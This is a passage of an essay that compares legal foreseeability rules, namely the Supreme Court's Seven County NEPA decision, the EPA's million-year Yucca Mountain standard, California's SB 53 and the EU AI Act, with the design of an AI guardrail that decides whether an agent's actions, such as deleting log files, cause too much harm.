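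The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Kavanaugh (2025) held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if it can foresee that its own project will lead to them. Effects of the project itself can still count even if they happen far away or much later, such as when run-off from a construction site harms fish many miles downstream. The line therefore depends on whether the harm comes from this project or another one, not on when it happens or whether it was foreseeable.

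Kavanaugh reasoned that the statute refers to the "proposed action", that the link to a separate project is too weak, and that the Board has no power over oil wells or refineries. He also complained that courts had made agencies study ever more remote effects, until reviews delayed or killed projects of every kind, including wind farms. He wrote that the law's purpose is "to inform agency decisionmaking, not to paralyze it", and concluded that courts should accept any reasonable line an agency draws.

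In this case, the ruling leaves out a large effect that nobody doubted was foreseeable. The counties themselves acknowledged that the railway's main purpose would be to carry oil. The Board had estimated that the additional oil could cause emissions equal to between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world total, and the upper figure is about what Sweden emits.

Sotomayor's concurrence, which two other justices joined, reached the same result for reasons that seem better. She argued that an agency has to consider an effect only if the information could change what it does. By law, railways must carry whatever goods customers reasonably ask them to, and the Board could not reject a line because of what others would do with the cargo, so it could not have acted on anything it learned by studying refineries. She added that the more power an agency has to prevent a harm, the more it must study that harm.

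Critics attacked the majority's reasoning about causes. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts that review should start from the proposed action, but examines the Court's next claim, that a separate project breaks the chain of proximate causation. Dan Farber, a law professor who writes for the same site, points out in The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) that courts accept equally long chains when deciding who has been harmed enough to sue. If the Board had refused the railway, the owners of the oil rights could probably have sued over their lost profits. It is hard to see why the link from railway to oil should be strong enough to support that lawsuit but too weak to bring the oil's climate effects into an environmental review.

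Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to limit most impact statements to 150 pages and two years, and Kavanaugh wrote that his analysis also applies to the amended law. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, note that the decision came when there was already considerable uncertainty about federal reviews. About a month after the ruling, several federal departments issued new review procedures that follow it.

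If a guardrail followed Kavanaugh's rule for the log files, it would count the failed audit, because that is a late effect of the deletion itself. It might ignore a new fraud by an employee who has noticed that records disappear, because the fraud would be someone else's project. Sotomayor's rule would be more useful. Suppose the threshold for excess harm is 0.02, the effects already estimated add up to 0.005, and a further effect could add at most 0.001. The predictor can skip that effect, because the total would stay below the threshold and the decision would not change. If the estimate so far were 0.0195, the same effect could push the total over the threshold, so it would be worth studying. Unlike the Board, a guardrail always has the power to block an action, so it can't leave out an effect for lack of authority.

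### Waste that stays dangerous for a million years

Yucca Mountain is a ridge in the Nevada desert where the US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel. The repository has never opened, but regulators had to decide how far into the future it must protect people, and they revised their decision after losing in court.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first issued a standard for the site in 2001. It limited the radiation dose that a person living nearby could receive from leaks to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The Department of Energy also had to calculate doses after that period, up to their peak, but the standard set no limit on them. Containers that held for 10,000 years and then failed could have met the standard, however large the dose that followed.

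EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) explains that growing uncertainty was the overriding reason for stopping at 10,000 years. But Congress had required EPA to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which in 1995 had found no scientific basis for that cut-off. The Academy reported that some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years. It also judged that the geology would be stable enough for calculations over about a million years, and recommended assessing the site for the time when risk would be greatest.

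In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year limit because EPA had departed from the Academy's advice without sufficiently justifying the departure on policy grounds. The court did not decide that 10,000 years is too short for regulation in general, or that the 15-millirem limit was unsafe. EPA's replacement kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a 100-millirem limit from then until one million years.

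The new horizon rests on evidence about when the danger peaks and how long the model of the site remains usable. Designers could set a guardrail's horizon in the same way, separately for each kind of harm. For the log files, it could run until the last audit or lawsuit that might need them, while for asbestos it would have to run for decades. A single fixed horizon for all queries is easier to program, but no such evidence supports it.

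EPA's treatment of uncertainty is more questionable. A projected dose of 50 millirem fails the standard just before year 10,000 and passes just after it. The agency argued that projections that far ahead deserve less confidence, and that a strict limit would no longer be a reasonable test. That may be true of the calculations, but 50 millirem is as harmful to a person who receives it after year 10,000 as before. Uncertainty could equally be a reason for a stricter limit, as it is under the cautious committee rule.

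EPA also had to decide how to combine the results of many simulated futures. It first proposed using the median, the middle result, so that a few extreme simulations couldn't decide the outcome. The final rule uses the mean, so a small chance of a very large dose can make the site fail. Suppose 95 simulations out of 100 give a peak dose of 10 millirem and the other five give 3,000. The median is 10, which is below the limit of 100, but the mean is about 160, so the site fails.

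The calculation still excludes very unlikely events, meaning those with a probability below one in 100 million per year. That cut-off is equivalent to one in 10,000 over the original horizon of 10,000 years. Over the new horizon of a million years, however, an event just below the cut-off has a probability of nearly 1%, and the chance that at least one of ten such independent events happens is nearly 10%.

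According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the Academy found no scientific basis for predicting what people will do thousands of years from now. EPA therefore assumed a hypothetical person who lives as the residents of nearby Amargosa Valley do today, and a standard scenario in which somebody drills into the site. It also allowed the calculations to treat the climate as constant after 10,000 years. The calculations estimate the dose that this person would receive under those assumptions.

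Yucca Mountain is therefore a weaker precedent for long forecasts than the figure of a million years suggests. Container corrosion and the movement of water through rock follow fairly regular physical processes, but EPA had to fix people's future choices by assumption. The habit of discarding records would affect the distant future almost entirely through such choices. A predictor can still answer a conditional question, such as how much fraud the habit would hide if companies and auditors went on working as they do now. Its designers would have to remember that the answer is not a forecast of how much fraud there will be.

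### The wording of the AI rules

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses foreseeability to define which dangers developers must deal with. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model, or the model's use, will materially contribute to one of several disasters. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, cause at least $1 billion in damage. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

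The law sets no time horizon and no numerical threshold for "foreseeable" or "material". It counts harms that come about through other people, such as an attack that somebody else carries out with a material contribution from a model. But the deaths or damage must arise from a single incident. A model that helped cause a hundred separate accidents, each with 40 serious injuries, would have contributed to 4,000 injuries without meeting the definition. The definition therefore also excludes harms that build up slowly, even if everyone can foresee them.

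The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Providers must assess known and reasonably foreseeable risks from intended use. They must also assess risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Kavanaugh's rule, by contrast, let the Board set aside what other people would foreseeably do with a railway.

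The Act sets a limit similar to Sotomayor's. Its risk-management duties cover only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. Providers must also update the risk assessment throughout the system's life, using data from its actual use. A harm that nobody could foresee when the system went on sale can therefore enter the assessment after the first cases appear.

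Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 to describe how its models should think and behave, the model itself is to weigh harms using a list of factors rather than a set rule. The factors include how probable the harm is given the plausible reasons for a request, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. They also include whether Claude would cause the harm directly or more distantly, through someone else's free choice. The list has no time horizon or numerical threshold.

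The factor about distance is related to the idea of proximate cause, and it needs care in a guardrail. Suppose a user has a 0.02 probability of misusing an answer to hurt someone. That figure already accounts for the user's freedom not to. If a guardrail then halves it to 0.01 because the user, not the AI, would do the hurting, it discounts the same free choice twice, unless its designers also believe that enabling a harm is less bad than causing one. That belief may be reasonable, but it rests on the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm, which doesn't change how likely anyone is to get hurt.

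Reversibility is more helpful, because a guardrail can often check it without forecasting anything. If the agent moves the logs to cheap storage instead of deleting them, people can bring them back when an unexpected need arises. Under the constitution, Claude should take special care over destructive actions, and the moment just before one is a good time to stop and ask a person. NEPA likewise requires agencies to report any irreversible commitment of resources. The factor has to be limited to things that people could otherwise restore, though, because every option, including doing nothing, irreversibly changes who is born.

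The constitution also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the best response to all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the help to hurt others. Other tasks are fine to help with even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result. This makes the decision more like regulation than like judging whether one person is to blame.

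### Which reasons carry over to an AI

Liability rules protect defendants as well as victims. Legal Planet gives two reasons for limiting liability: a defendant might otherwise owe far more than their fault deserves, and the fear of crushing, unpredictable claims might discourage ordinary activity. The first reason doesn't apply to a guardrail, since blocking a deletion punishes nobody. The second reason does apply, because a guardrail that blocked every action with remote consequences would make the agent useless. But comparing each action with abstention already prevents most of this excessive blocking, without excluding any effect for which there is evidence.

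Leaving an effect out of an environmental review also matters less than leaving it out of a guardrail's estimate. Officials who read an impact statement can still consider the oil, and other agencies still have to approve the wells. When a guardrail omits an effect, the action may run without any further check. If there is a later safeguard, the guardrail's designers can include it in the estimate. For example, if a person reviews deleted files before they are permanently erased and catches 90% of mistakes, the probability of losing a needed record falls to a tenth of what it was.

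Cardozo's test depends heavily on what a person can notice. A guard helping a passenger onto a moving train has no time to look inside a parcel, but an AI predictor might have the shipping record. It might also have a record of an investigation that began this morning, or be trained on thousands of audits that show which files matter. If "foreseeable" meant what an ordinary careful person would foresee, the guardrail would have to ignore harm that its predictor forecast but that person would miss. The limit should instead depend on the evidence available to the predictor. The human standard still works as a minimum, since a predictor that misses what any competent auditor would notice isn't ready to be used.

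Greater ability to process evidence doesn't help where no evidence exists, so a predictor can't forecast whether a stranger's delay will lead to a better or worse century any more than the guard could. Effort is also limited. The Board could write thousands of pages about one railway, but a guardrail may have to make thousands of decisions a day, so it has even more reason to skip effects that couldn't change its decision.

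The largest difference is scale. Cardozo was judging two guards and one package, and neither guard needed to consider a one-in-a-million chance that it held explosives. But if a railroad's guards push a million passengers with parcels aboard, the chance of at least one explosion is about 63%. The company can foresee that risk and change its rules about parcels, even though no guard could foresee any particular explosion. An AI model may make the same kind of decision millions of times, which puts its designers in the company's position. For the log files, they would have to ask how many frauds the agent's deletions will hide across all the companies that use it, even if the risk at any one company is too small to notice.
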